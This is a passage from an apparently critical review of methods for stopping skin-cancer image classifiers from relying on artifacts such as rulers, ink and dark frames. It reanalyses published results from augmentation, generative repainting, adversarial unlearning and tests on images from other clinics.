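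The researchers describe the increase in errors as negligible, and Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025) repeated this in a journal version. The 2023 results don't support that claim for every network. The Vision Transformer trained with rulers lost 8 to 10 points of F1 at every insertion rate, and the untreated version did better even on test images with rulers pasted in (87.5% against 80.2%). EfficientNet trained with frames lost 7 points on ordinary images and gained nothing on images with frames. The two untreated versions of DenseNet and EfficientNet differ by about 1.4 points. If that is a fair guide to the variation between runs, these losses are too large to be chance.

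Switch counts don't reveal such losses because they compare a network only with itself, so a network that called every lesion benign would never switch. The counts also depend on which artifacts are pasted. In *Mitigating bias with Targeted Data Augmentations*, a poster on the same method, Mikołajczyk and Grochowski reported a large difference between frames and the other artifacts they inserted, hair and rulers, and suspected that the mix of masks affects the results.

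Pasted rulers may not affect classifiers the way real ones do. Rulers were more common beside malignant lesions in the hand-labelled images, so a pasted ruler should raise the malignancy score. But between 79% and 97% of the prediction switches in untreated networks went from malignant to benign. The pasted rulers may have covered parts of some lesions, or the networks may have linked particular ruler designs with benign lesions.

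The training and test artifacts also came from the same pasting procedure, so a network could learn to ignore sharp-edged, digitally inserted frames and still respond to the soft shadow of a real lens. The Heidelberg photographs of lesions with and without real ink would be a fairer test for ink. For rulers, researchers could use Wegley and colleagues' masks to cut rulers from one collection for training and from another for testing.

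### Generated lesions

A generative model could avoid visible signs of pasting by producing the whole image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. Researchers use GANs to produce extra melanoma images, which are scarce. But a GAN learns from the same image collections as the classifier and can copy their artifacts.

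For *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, the researchers trained GANs on about 30,000 ISIC images. One conditional GAN learned both classes, with the label as an input, and two unconditional GANs learned one class each. The researchers counted artifacts by hand in 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant images from each source.

| Source of images | Benign with frame | Malignant with frame | Odds ratio, frames | Benign with ruler | Malignant with ruler | Odds ratio, rulers |
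|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 57 | 251 | 5.5 | 211 | 287 | 1.5 |
| Conditional GAN | 84 | 365 | 6.3 | 186 | 110 | 0.5 |
| Unconditional GANs | 78 | 381 | 7.3 | 94 | 41 | 0.4 |

Both kinds of GAN strengthened the link between frames and malignancy. The counts understate this, because the frames on generated benign lesions were all faint shadows or borders a few pixels wide, while the malignant lesions had large black frames or strong shadows. Rare artifacts such as dust and dates disappeared. The researchers conclude that GANs amplify strong biases and weaken small ones, but the link between rulers and malignancy reversed, so that rulers in generated images are associated with benign lesions.

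They then added 15,000 generated malignant images to a training set with 4,085 real ones and counted how many of the 7,530 test diagnoses switched when they inserted an artifact. Each count is an average over five versions of the artifact.

| Training images | Switched by frames | Switched by rulers | Switched by dense hair | F1, original test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 129 | 81 | 109 | 92.0% |
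| Real plus conditional GAN | 223 | 79 | 439 | 89.7% |
| Real plus unconditional GAN | 59 | 81 | 122 | 91.5% |

If the hand counts are representative, both generated sets raised the odds ratio for frames in the training data from 5.5 to about 9. Yet the network trained with the conditional GAN's images became more sensitive to frames, while the one trained with the unconditional GAN's images became less sensitive. The strength of the link in the training images therefore doesn't predict how strongly the network responds. The fall from 129 to 59 is also uncertain, because the effects of the five frames on the network trained on real images varied widely (standard deviation 119). Of the several mixtures of real and generated images the researchers tried, only this one did no worse than real images alone.

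The network could also have learned a different shortcut. The generated images were all malignant and made up 79% of the malignant training images, so any texture typical of the GAN would have strongly predicted malignancy during training. The test images were all real, so the test could not show whether the network had learned this shortcut.

### Repainting the background with a diffusion model

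A safer way to use a generative model is to keep the real lesion and generate only what surrounds it. *MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) does this with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that produces images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. The method assumes that a hospital has about 100 unlabelled images, called target images, from the setting where it wants to use the classifier.

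1. They fine-tune the diffusion model on the labelled training images, with prompts that name the class, benign or malignant.
2. They erase the lesions from the target images and fine-tune the model further on the backgrounds, tied to an otherwise meaningless word in the prompt.
3. They cover the lesion in each training image with a mask and let the model repaint everything else, using a prompt with both the class and the new word.
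4. They train the classifier on the original and the repainted images together.

The skin lesion experiment used an extreme training set built from ISIC 2018 images, in which all 228 malignant images had a ruler and none of the 811 benign ones did. Another 187 images with coloured patches had to be left out because the patches would have been a second strong cue. The target images were 50 malignant lesions without a ruler and 50 benign ones with a ruler. The test set had 70 images for each of the four combinations of diagnosis and ruler presence, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

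| Training | Ruler link as in training | Ruler link reversed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 93.0% | 14.6% | 53.8% |
| Lesion only, rest masked | 67.1% | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| Original and repainted images | 74.6% | 34.4% | 54.5% |
| Reference network, trained on both kinds of image | 62.8% | 74.2% | 68.5% |

Repainting cut the gap between the two kinds of test image from 78 points to 40, so the network relied less on rulers, but its mean accuracy barely changed and stayed close to chance. Masking the background did about as well, since the uncertainty ranges overlap. The network trained on lesions alone still lost 29 points when the link was reversed, although its training images showed no rulers beside the lesions. It probably used something that tends to accompany rulers, such as the lesion's size or marks that cross it.

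The repainting often failed to add or remove the ruler as intended. According to a ruler detector with 98.5% accuracy, the diffusion model added rulers to 39.3% of the benign images and removed them from 46.9% of the malignant ones. The odds ratio between rulers and malignancy is therefore about 1.7 within the repainted images. Over the whole training set, it would be about 13 with one repainted copy of each original and about 3 with five copies. The class name in the prompt may be partly responsible, because the word "malignant" appeared in the model's training data only with images that contained rulers.

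Jin and colleagues point out that the method fails if the misleading feature overlaps the lesion, and that the model tended to memorise the target images when given only 10 to 20 of them. They also recommend collecting real images where possible. In a parallel experiment on bird photographs, adding 2,500 generated images helped about as much as adding 100 real ones.

Diffusion models can also leave traces. In *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026), researchers painted healthy skin over the lesions in 334 photographs, and human reviewers rejected 25 of the results for visible flaws. Less visible flaws can be far more common. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) generated whole dermoscopic images, and 78.5% to 84.8% of those made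 to represent a typical melanoma or benign lesion fell outside the colour range of 99% of real images. Correcting the model's starting noise reduced this to between 6.6% and 13.3%.

Rahman and colleagues also tried to change one feature of a lesion at a time. When they increased pigmentation, a separate network's score for a blue-whitish veil, another warning sign, rose more than twice as much as its score for pigmentation. They were making images to audit classifiers, not to train them, but the finding supports keeping the real lesion in training images. The repainted background could still drift in colour, but this would do less harm in MaskMedPaint than in the GAN experiment, provided that images of both classes are repainted equally often.

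### Repainting the skin without a generative model

*CAMEO* avoids generative models, partly because they can alter a lesion's border or pigment without anyone noticing. It uses heatmaps from an ordinary network to identify the lesion, keeps those pixels, and replaces the rest with computer-drawn skin in one of six tones, from very light to deep brown, with some noise and shading to make it look real. It then recomputes each heatmap after adding imperceptible noise to the image. If the heatmap changes a lot, the image gets two repainted copies instead of one, with a wider range of tones.

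The CAMEO network was trained on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000, plus repainted copies of both classes. A baseline network was trained on the original images alone. When each of 150 test lesions was placed on six skin tones, the diagnosis flipped in 19.8% of cases for the baseline and 5.4% for CAMEO. Accuracy on 342 ordinary test images was 84.8% for the baseline and 83.6% for CAMEO, a difference well within chance. Over five training runs, swapping the background lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for the baseline and 2.1 points for CAMEO.

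Random backgrounds in colours unlike skin worked as well as realistic skin tones (81.6% and 81.0% accuracy on swapped backgrounds). Adversarial unlearning of the brightness at the image border reached only 73.4%, no better than the untreated network. An early version that filled the background with one flat colour scored 56.4%, and the researchers think the flat colour had become a shortcut. Only the final version repainted both classes equally, so the flat colour may have been more common in one class.

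The success of random backgrounds is reassuring because that network had not trained on the kind of skin used in the test. But the test images came from the same masks and compositing program as the training images. The masks are also poor, with an average overlap of 0.42 with outlines drawn for the same lesions, where 1 is a perfect match. A simple brightness threshold reached 0.55. Where a mask misses part of a lesion, the program replaces that part with skin, so it can change the lesion as well as the background.

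CAMEO hardly improved performance on real dark skin. On 100 images of darker-skinned patients from elsewhere in the ISIC archive, it classified 66 correctly, compared with 64 for the untreated network. A network trained on all the original HAM10000 images, without balancing the classes, classified 82 correctly.

CAMEO's effect on rulers and dark corners is unknown, because the researchers changed only the skin tone in their paired test. Repainting erases artifacts outside the mask, but the original images stay in the training set. If rulers appear in 40% of the melanomas and 10% of the benign images, adding one ruler-free copy of every image halves both shares but lowers the odds ratio only from 6 to 4.75. Pasting rulers into half the images weakens the link much more, lowering the odds ratio to 1.9.

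### Effects on cues that nobody edited

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues trained some networks with frames and others with rulers, and had both artifacts available for testing. They report only how each network responded to the artifact it was trained with. Inserting rulers into the test images of the frame-trained networks would have shown whether their reliance had shifted to rulers.

The GAN study is the only one of these to measure several artifacts in the same networks. Images from the unconditional GAN halved the number of diagnoses that frames switched, made no difference for rulers and slightly raised the number for dense hair. Images from the conditional GAN weren't designed to change the role of hair, but they quadrupled the number of diagnoses that dense hair switched, from 109 to 439, and 344 of those switches went from benign to malignant. Dense hair was less common on malignant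 lesions in both the real and the generated images, so a learned link between hair and melanoma can't explain the increase. The network may have become more sensitive to fine, dark lines of any kind, which the GANs rarely drew as hair.

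## Results on images from other clinics and cameras

Most of the tests so far used images from the archive that also supplied the training images, sometimes with an artifact pasted in or the split rearranged. A clinic needs to know how well a classifier works on its own patients and cameras. Researchers estimate this with external data, which are images from places that supplied no training images. If a correction stops a network from relying on a shortcut that fails elsewhere, the AUC on external data should rise, even if it falls on images from the training archive.

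Tests on images from other clinics are realistic but hard to interpret. A new clinic also has different patients, diseases and lenses, and any of these can change the AUC more than an artifact does. An artifact can also predict the diagnosis at both the original clinic and the new one. If doctors everywhere tend to put rulers beside suspicious lesions, a network that stops using rulers will score lower at both.

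### The test collections

Five collections appear in most of these studies.

| Collection | Origin | Type of image | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, dermoscopic | Teaching collection | Dermoscopic | 872 or 1,011 |
| Atlas, clinical | Teaching collection | Ordinary photographs | 839 or 1,011 |
| PH2 | Portuguese hospital | Dermoscopic | 200 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Brazil | Smartphone photographs | 531 of 2,298 |
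| Asan | Asan Medical Center, Seoul | Ordinary photographs | 852 |
| MClass, dermoscopic | ISIC archive | Dermoscopic | 100 |
| MClass, clinical | Benchmark for comparing programs with dermatologists | Ordinary photographs | 100 |

The Atlas numbers differ because Bissoto and colleagues kept only melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses, while Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used all 1,011 lesions. Each MClass set has 20 malignant and 80 benign lesions. The dermoscopic MClass images come from the ISIC archive, so they are not really external. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei removed the images that were also in their training data, but the rest may still share cameras and imaging habits with that data.

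The Atlas has a dermoscopic and a clinical picture of each lesion, so a difference in AUC between the two sets comes from the pictures, not the lesions. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei trained five networks on dermoscopic images without any correction. The networks had AUCs of 0.757 to 0.819 on the dermoscopic Atlas pictures and 0.528 to 0.616 on the clinical ones, a drop of 0.19 to 0.23 for each network.

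### Networks that never saw the background

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues took the networks they had trained on images with an average background and tested them on the dermoscopic Atlas images, after giving those images the same background. The table shows the AUCs alongside those of the networks trained on original backgrounds.

| What the network saw | Original background | Average background | Fall |
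|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.835 | 0.771 | 0.064 |
| Lesion blacked out along its outline | 0.723 | 0.690 | 0.033 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.713 | 0.672 | 0.041 |
| Black box over at least 70% of the image | 0.715 | 0.641 | 0.074 |

Erasing the background lowered the AUC on whole Atlas images by 0.064, more than the 0.048 lost on ISIC images. If the background had supplied only shortcuts peculiar to ISIC, the Atlas score should have stayed the same or risen. The outlines probably explain part of the drop, because a program drew them for the Atlas. The network may also have lost useful information about the surrounding skin, or a shortcut that works in both collections.

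Some information outside the lesion seems to carry over (bottom row). A network that saw less than a third of each picture reached 0.715 on the Atlas, about the same as on ISIC (0.711). Part of this comes from the size and position of the box, which gave 0.641 on their own. The rest must come from the visible strip of background. It could be sun-damaged skin, which is a legitimate clue, or a habit that photographers in both places share. An external test can't distinguish between these, and it doesn't lower a network's score for using a shortcut that also works at the new site.

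### Trap-trained networks on the Atlas

Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on their trap sets, which exaggerate the links between artifacts and diagnosis, and also tested them on the Atlas. The table shows the networks' AUCs on the Atlas and on the trap test.

| Network | Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inceptionv4 | Standard | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
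| Inceptionv4 | Average background | 0.558 | 0.724 | – |
| ResNet18 | Standard | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet18 | Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| ResNet18 | Unlearning seven artifacts | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| ResNet152 | Unlearning seven artifacts | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

The methods rank differently on the two tests. For ResNet18, the average background gave by far the best result on the trap test but the worst on the dermoscopic Atlas images. Unlearning helped much less on the trap test but gave the best result on the Atlas.

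The ResNet18 that did worse than guessing on the trap test still had an AUC of 0.722 on the Atlas. Inceptionv4 scored 0.785 there after training on a trap set and 0.835 after training on an ordinary split, so the exaggerated links lowered its AUC by about 0.05. Its drop on the trap test was much larger, probably because few Atlas images contradict the links as systematically as the trap images do.

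Bissoto and colleagues conclude that unlearning improved results only on the clinical Atlas images, where the AUC rose from 0.634 to 0.701. But those two figures come from different networks, an untreated Inceptionv4 and a treated ResNet152. On the dermoscopic images, these networks had nearly equal AUCs (0.785 and 0.784). The only comparison within one type of network is for ResNet18, where the AUC rose with unlearning on both sets of images, by 0.038 on the dermoscopic ones and 0.024 on the clinical ones.

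The clinical gain is no larger than the 0.024 gap between the untreated Inceptionv4 and ResNet18, and it equals the spread between the treated network's own runs. The dermoscopic gain is more convincing, since the spreads between runs were 0.021 and 0.009. However, the treated networks trained for a second round of 100 epochs. If the untreated ones stopped after the first round, longer training could explain some of the improvement.

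### GroupDRO and NoiseCrop on four collections

In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues tested GroupDRO and NoiseCrop on PH2, PAD-UFES-20 and both kinds of Atlas image. GroupDRO optimizes training for the worst-performing artifact group, and NoiseCrop replaces the image background with noise at test time. The team trained networks at several bias factors and plotted the AUCs without reporting their numerical values, so only the direction of each result is certain.

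| Collection | Artifacts | GroupDRO alone | GroupDRO with NoiseCrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | Dark corners, hair | Better at every bias factor | Worse |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Ink, hair | No separate result described | Better at every bias factor |
| Atlas, clinical | Hair, a few dark corners, unfamiliar rulers | Better at high bias only | Worse |
| Atlas, dermoscopic | Hair, a few dark corners, unfamiliar rulers | No gain | Worse |

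They summarise this as an improvement on three of the four collections when the training data are strongly biased, which is true only if one picks the better method for each collection. GroupDRO alone clearly helped on two, and adding NoiseCrop helped on one. A clinic can't make that choice without labelled images of its own, which it could also use for training.

The gains were most consistent on outside images with artifacts that were common in training, such as the dark corners in nearly every PH2 picture and the ink in PAD-UFES-20. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to ignore a known set of artifacts without turning to clinically meaningful features.

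The first half of that conclusion fits the results well, although there were only four collections and the researchers looked for the explanation after seeing the results. The second half doesn't follow, because an artifact can only mislead a network if it is in the picture. A network that had completely stopped using dark corners would do no better than an untreated one on images without them. We would therefore expect the lack of a gain on the dermoscopic Atlas from either a successful correction or a narrow one.

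The group's 2023 study of coloured squares supports this interpretation. Bissoto and colleagues also tested those networks on 8,201 dermoscopic images from a Barcelona hospital and on the 839 clinical Atlas photographs. As on the HAM10000 images, the strength of the link between squares and diagnosis in training hardly mattered unless the test images had squares in the same colours. Removing a shortcut may therefore prevent the harm it causes without making the network better at diagnosing skin lesions.

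Relying on a shortcut can even improve results on external data. On PAD-UFES-20, the AUC rose slightly as the training data became more biased, while on PH2 it fell slightly. Bissoto and colleagues take both trends as signs that the networks were exploiting biases. In the trap training sets, ink appears with melanoma more often as the bias factor rises. If the Brazilian doctors also tended to mark suspicious lesions, a network that associated ink with melanoma would do better on PAD-UFES-20.

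### Why NoiseCrop did worse

NoiseCrop gave the best results on the ISIC trap test but failed on three of the four collections. Bissoto and colleagues think it is unlikely that the noisy background confused the networks, because it did no such harm on the trap test. They find it more plausible, and more worrying, that removing the background took away weak cues that nobody had annotated. If so, the higher scores of the networks that kept the background may have been too optimistic.

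This is possible, but the argument against the first explanation is weak. On the trap test, masking removed misleading cues, and this large benefit could have hidden some harm from the noise. NoiseCrop did lower the AUC on ISIC images at low bias factors, where there was less benefit to hide the harm.

Inaccurate lesion outlines may also have contributed to NoiseCrop's worse results. NoiseCrop relies on a program to outline lesions when no reference outline exists, and the clinical photographs look very different from dermoscopic images. Maron and colleagues suspected the same problem when their cut-out lesions did worse on images from German hospitals. But PH2 comes with a dermatologist's outlines, and NoiseCrop did worse there too, so outlines can't be the whole explanation. Testing NoiseCrop with hand-drawn outlines and a plain skin-coloured background on the same collections would separate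 the three possible causes.

### Unlearning the camera

Clinics differ in more than rulers and ink, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also used adversarial unlearning to remove information about the camera from the networks' features. They had no camera labels, but the ISIC organisers had told them that an image's dimensions are linked to where it came from. They therefore used image size as a stand-in for the camera and kept the eight most common sizes, which cover 98% of the 35,574 training images. All the images were resized to 256 by 256 pixels before training, so the original size could affect the networks only through traces such as sharpness, colour or framing.

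They trained five types of network on the original ISIC images, without the artificial skew they added for their ink and ruler experiments. Each network had either no extra head or a head that detected image size, with one of the three unlearning algorithms. The table gives the AUCs.

| Network | Training | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical | Asan | MClass, dermoscopic | MClass, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
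| EfficientNet-B3 | Standard | 0.757 | 0.565 | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.775 |
| | Learning Not to Learn | 0.709 | 0.562 | 0.570 | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| | Turning a Blind Eye | 0.811 | 0.629 | 0.685 | 0.877 | 0.889 |
| | Hybrid | 0.761 | 0.562 | 0.656 | 0.882 | 0.838 |
| ResNet-101 | Standard | 0.802 | 0.606 | 0.704 | 0.877 | 0.819 |
| | Learning Not to Learn | 0.776 | 0.540 | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.748 |
| | Turning a Blind Eye | 0.746 | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.809 | 0.808 |
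| | Hybrid | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.723 | 0.870 | 0.739 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Standard | 0.819 | 0.616 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.744 |
| | Learning Not to Learn | 0.776 | 0.597 | 0.746 | 0.821 | 0.778 |
| | Turning a Blind Eye | 0.817 | 0.674 | 0.857 | 0.908 | 0.768 |
| | Hybrid | 0.784 | 0.650 | 0.785 | 0.818 | 0.807 |
| DenseNet | Standard | 0.775 | 0.559 | 0.655 | 0.851 | 0.695 |
| | Learning Not to Learn | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.750 | 0.859 | 0.689 |
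| | Turning a Blind Eye | 0.809 | 0.622 | 0.743 | 0.863 | 0.788 |
| | Hybrid | 0.760 | 0.596 | 0.872 | 0.843 | 0.776 |
| Inception-v3 | Standard | 0.762 | 0.528 | 0.671 | 0.784 | 0.605 |
| | Learning Not to Learn | 0.784 | 0.556 | 0.729 | 0.809 | 0.583 |
| | Turning a Blind Eye | 0.751 | 0.593 | 0.735 | 0.818 | 0.746 |
| | Hybrid | 0.722 | 0.537 | 0.775 | 0.847 | 0.706 |

Turning a Blind Eye beat standard training in 18 of 25 comparisons, the hybrid did so in 16 and Learning Not to Learn in 10. Turning a Blind Eye won all five comparisons with each of EfficientNet-B3 and DenseNet, four with each of ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3, and none with ResNet-101.

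Averaged over the five networks, Turning a Blind Eye raised the AUC by 0.072 on both Asan and the clinical MClass photographs, 0.037 on the clinical Atlas, 0.025 on the dermoscopic MClass images and only 0.004 on the dermoscopic Atlas. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suggest that the clinical photographs gained most because they differ most from the training images. The results are less encouraging for clinics that use a dermatoscope, because the smallest gain was on the Atlas, the only external dermoscopic collection in the table.

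### How much of the gain is chance

The table has no measure of variation between runs, but a repeated result in the paper gives a rough one. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei list ResNeXt-101 with Learning Not to Learn on the camera type a second time, in an experiment on gradient reversal. The two sets of AUCs should be the same or nearly so, but they differ by up to 0.028, so differences below about 0.03 mean little. Of the 18 gains from Turning a Blind Eye, 16 are larger than that. Four of its seven losses are too, all for ResNet-101. The gains are probably real for most of the networks, but so is the failure on ResNet-101, which the researchers don't explain.

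The MClass results are also uncertain because each set has only 20 malignant lesions. An AUC of 0.85 on such a set has a standard error of about 0.06. Comparing two networks on the same lesions is more precise, but a few lesions can still determine which network scores higher.

Chance variation in the untreated networks' scores may have exaggerated some gains. The largest gain in Turning a Blind Eye was on Asan, where EfficientNet-B3's AUC rose from 0.477 to 0.685. The untreated score of 0.477 is worse than guessing and far below the other untreated networks' scores of 0.655 to 0.768. If this was an unusually bad run, a second run without any unlearning would probably have scored higher too. ResNet-101 had the best untreated scores on both MClass sets, so its scores had more room to fall. Running each untreated network several times would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

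The researchers then focused on ResNeXt-101 because it scored highest on three of the five test sets. Choosing a network by its test results slightly inflates its scores, but has less effect on the comparison between treated and untreated versions.

### A baseline from the wrong network

A shorter table in the paper compares the best configurations of ResNeXt-101, but its untreated row is identical to the EfficientNet-B3 row above on all five sets. The appendix repeats the comparison with the ResNeXt-101 figures, so the researchers most likely copied the wrong row into the shorter table.

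On some sets, the error makes unlearning look much better than it is. On Asan, Turning a Blind Eye appears to raise the AUC from 0.477 to 0.857, a gain of 0.380, but the true gain for this network is 0.089. On the clinical MClass photographs, the error turns a small gain (0.744 to 0.768) into a small loss. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei report the Asan gain correctly in their text, as 11.6% relative to the untreated network.

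### Cameras, ink and rulers together

The appendix also has results for heads that unlearn ink or rulers, and for 14 pairs that combine one of these heads with the camera head. The table shows the best single head for each target, the best pair of each kind and the worst pair, ranked by average AUC over the five sets.

| Unlearned | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical | Asan | MClass, dermoscopic | MClass, clinical | Average |
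|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.819 | 0.616 | 0.768 | 0.853 | 0.744 | 0.760 |
| Camera | 0.817 | 0.674 | 0.857 | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.805 |
| Ink | 0.788 | 0.658 | 0.768 | 0.889 | 0.851 | 0.791 |
| Ruler | 0.818 | 0.610 | 0.760 | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.791 |
| Camera and ink, best pair | 0.801 | 0.656 | 0.840 | 0.811 | 0.820 | 0.786 |
| Camera and ruler, best pair | 0.828 | 0.640 | 0.747 | 0.880 | 0.824 | 0.784 |
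| Camera and ink, worst pair | 0.573 | 0.574 | 0.645 | 0.717 | 0.617 | 0.625 |

The single camera head had the best average and the best score on three of the five sets. Its average is only 0.014 higher than those of the ink and ruler heads, but most of their gain comes from the 20 malignant lesions in the clinical MClass set. Without that set, the average gain is 0.050 for the camera head, 0.012 for the ink head and 0.005 for the ruler head. The ink and ruler heads barely improved accuracy on the other four sets, even though a similar head had greatly reduced the false alarms that rulers caused in the Heidelberg test.

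About half of the 14 pairs did worse on average than no unlearning, which fits the suspicion that the seven heads in the 2020 study interfered with one another. The comparison between single heads and pairs isn't entirely fair, because with Turning a Blind Eye, a single head learned ten times as fast as the rest of the network. The researchers dropped this setting for pairs because it seemed to make training unstable.

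Unlearning the camera might work better than unlearning an artifact. In the two-clinic example, rulers and dark corners predicted melanoma only because they revealed which clinic had taken the picture, so a network that can't distinguish the clinics can't use either cue in that way. Unlearning the clinic also covers differences that nobody has annotated, such as colour rendering.

But when the clinics treat different patients, unlearning the clinic can also weaken the features that identify melanoma. If one clinic sees four times as many melanomas as the other, those features also help to identify the clinic, so unlearning it discourages the model from using them.

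The researchers did not test the camera-unlearned networks on the Heidelberg images with and without ink or rulers, so the results don't show whether unlearning the camera also reduces reliance on the artifacts that go with it. They warn that image size won't identify the camera in every dataset, and they recommend that clinics record the camera model with each image.

### Comparisons with dermatologists

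Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei write that many of their networks beat experienced dermatologists on MClass. The 157 dermatologists who classified the dermoscopic set scored 0.671, and the 145 who classified the clinical set scored 0.769. With the hybrid method, ResNeXt-101 rose from 0.744 to 0.807 on the clinical set, passing the dermatologists' score.

The comparison between the hybrid and the dermatologists isn't like-for-like. Each dermatologist gave only one answer per lesion, which isn't enough to calculate a true AUC, so the benchmark uses the average of their sensitivity and specificity instead. A dermatologist with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60% would score 0.70 on this measure, but would have an AUC of about 0.78 if their suspicion followed normal distributions of equal width for benign and malignant lesions. That difference of 0.08 is twice the hybrid's lead over the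 dermatologists. The dermatologists also judged each lesion from a single picture, whereas in practice they can ask about its history and examine the patient.

### Ink in the 2019 competition

The 2019 ISIC competition gives a broader view of how networks without a specific correction handle artifacts and images from new sources. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that 64 teams submitted 129 sets of predictions based on images alone. The test set had 8,238 images, mostly from Vienna and Barcelona, with others from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina. Medical students on research fellowships labeled the images that had hair over the lesion or pen marks anywhere in the picture.

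An analysis cited in a 2022 paper by Bissoto and colleagues found that hair, pen marks, ulceration and the institution that supplied the image all lowered accuracy, in a complicated way that depended on the diagnosis. Ulceration is part of the lesion, so it doesn't count as an artifact here. According to Bissoto and colleagues, ink was particularly harmful for recognising melanomas.

This differs from the Heidelberg result, where ink left sensitivity intact and caused false alarms, but the networks' different training images may explain why. The commercial network tested in Heidelberg had apparently learned to associate ink with melanoma. In the ISIC 2018 images, ink was slightly more common on benign lesions, and a network that learned this link would miss inked melanomas. A remedy aimed only at false alarms would not address these missed melanomas, which are the more dangerous error.

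The competition result is weaker evidence about cause than the Heidelberg study, in which researchers photographed the same lesions with and without ink. The competition result compares melanomas that have ink with other melanomas, and doctors may mark the ones that are harder to see or that need surgery.

The best program's balanced accuracy differed greatly between hospitals, at 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona images. Here balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers averaged over all the diagnoses, not just two. Both hospitals had also supplied training images, so their cameras were not new to the networks. The Barcelona images were meant to be closer to everyday practice, and they include lesions on nails and mucous membranes, as well as lesions too large for the lens.

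Part of the gap comes from diseases that were absent from the training data. Excluding images of these diseases raised the median balanced accuracy of the submissions on the Barcelona images from 42% to 49%, still far below the 68% on the Vienna images. The 25 best programs classified 47.1% of the images of unfamiliar diseases as malignant. Correcting a network for rulers or ink would not prevent these false alarms.

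Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues (2024), in *BCN20000*, later described the Barcelona collection and tested cropping on the roughly 20% of its images that have a dark frame. A program removed the frame where it could. Over six networks, balanced accuracy was 0.5 to 1.7 points higher with cropping, and 1.3 points higher on average. The researchers report an average increase of 2.5%, which doesn't match their table in either absolute or relative terms. The gains are small compared with the chance variation between the five training runs of each network, which had a spread of 1.1 to 4.7 points, although all six networks improved. The test images also came from the same hospital, which used three cameras for the whole collection, so the result is weak evidence of how cropping would work elsewhere.

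### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies test on outside images more often, but usually for other kinds of bias. *SWiFT* used four outside datasets for its skin experiments, including the Atlas and all 2,298 images of PAD-UFES-20, but it corrects networks for skin tone and gender, not for artifacts. *CAMEO*, which does address image backgrounds, reports that most skin datasets consist largely of images of light skin and that researchers don't systematically test the resulting networks on darker skin.

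A brief search found no external or prospective tests from 2025 or 2026 of skin classifiers corrected for artifacts. It also found none for dermatology foundation models, which are large networks that researchers train on many skin images and then adapt to particular tasks. Such tests may exist, but they are not prominent.

Untreated classifiers have been tested prospectively, on images collected from new patients after the program was finished. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, from 2023, reports such a test of the program that won the 2020 ISIC competition, which its developers trained only on public dermoscopic images. It evaluated how well the program diagnoses melanoma, not a remedy for artifacts. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei modelled their untreated network on the same program.

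A prospective study could also test the effect of artifacts with little extra work. Doctors would photograph each new lesion with and without a ruler or ink, as in Heidelberg, and the researchers would score both pictures with the original and the corrected network. Comparing the scores with the eventual diagnoses would show whether the correction had also made the network more accurate on patients from a clinic that was not in its training data.
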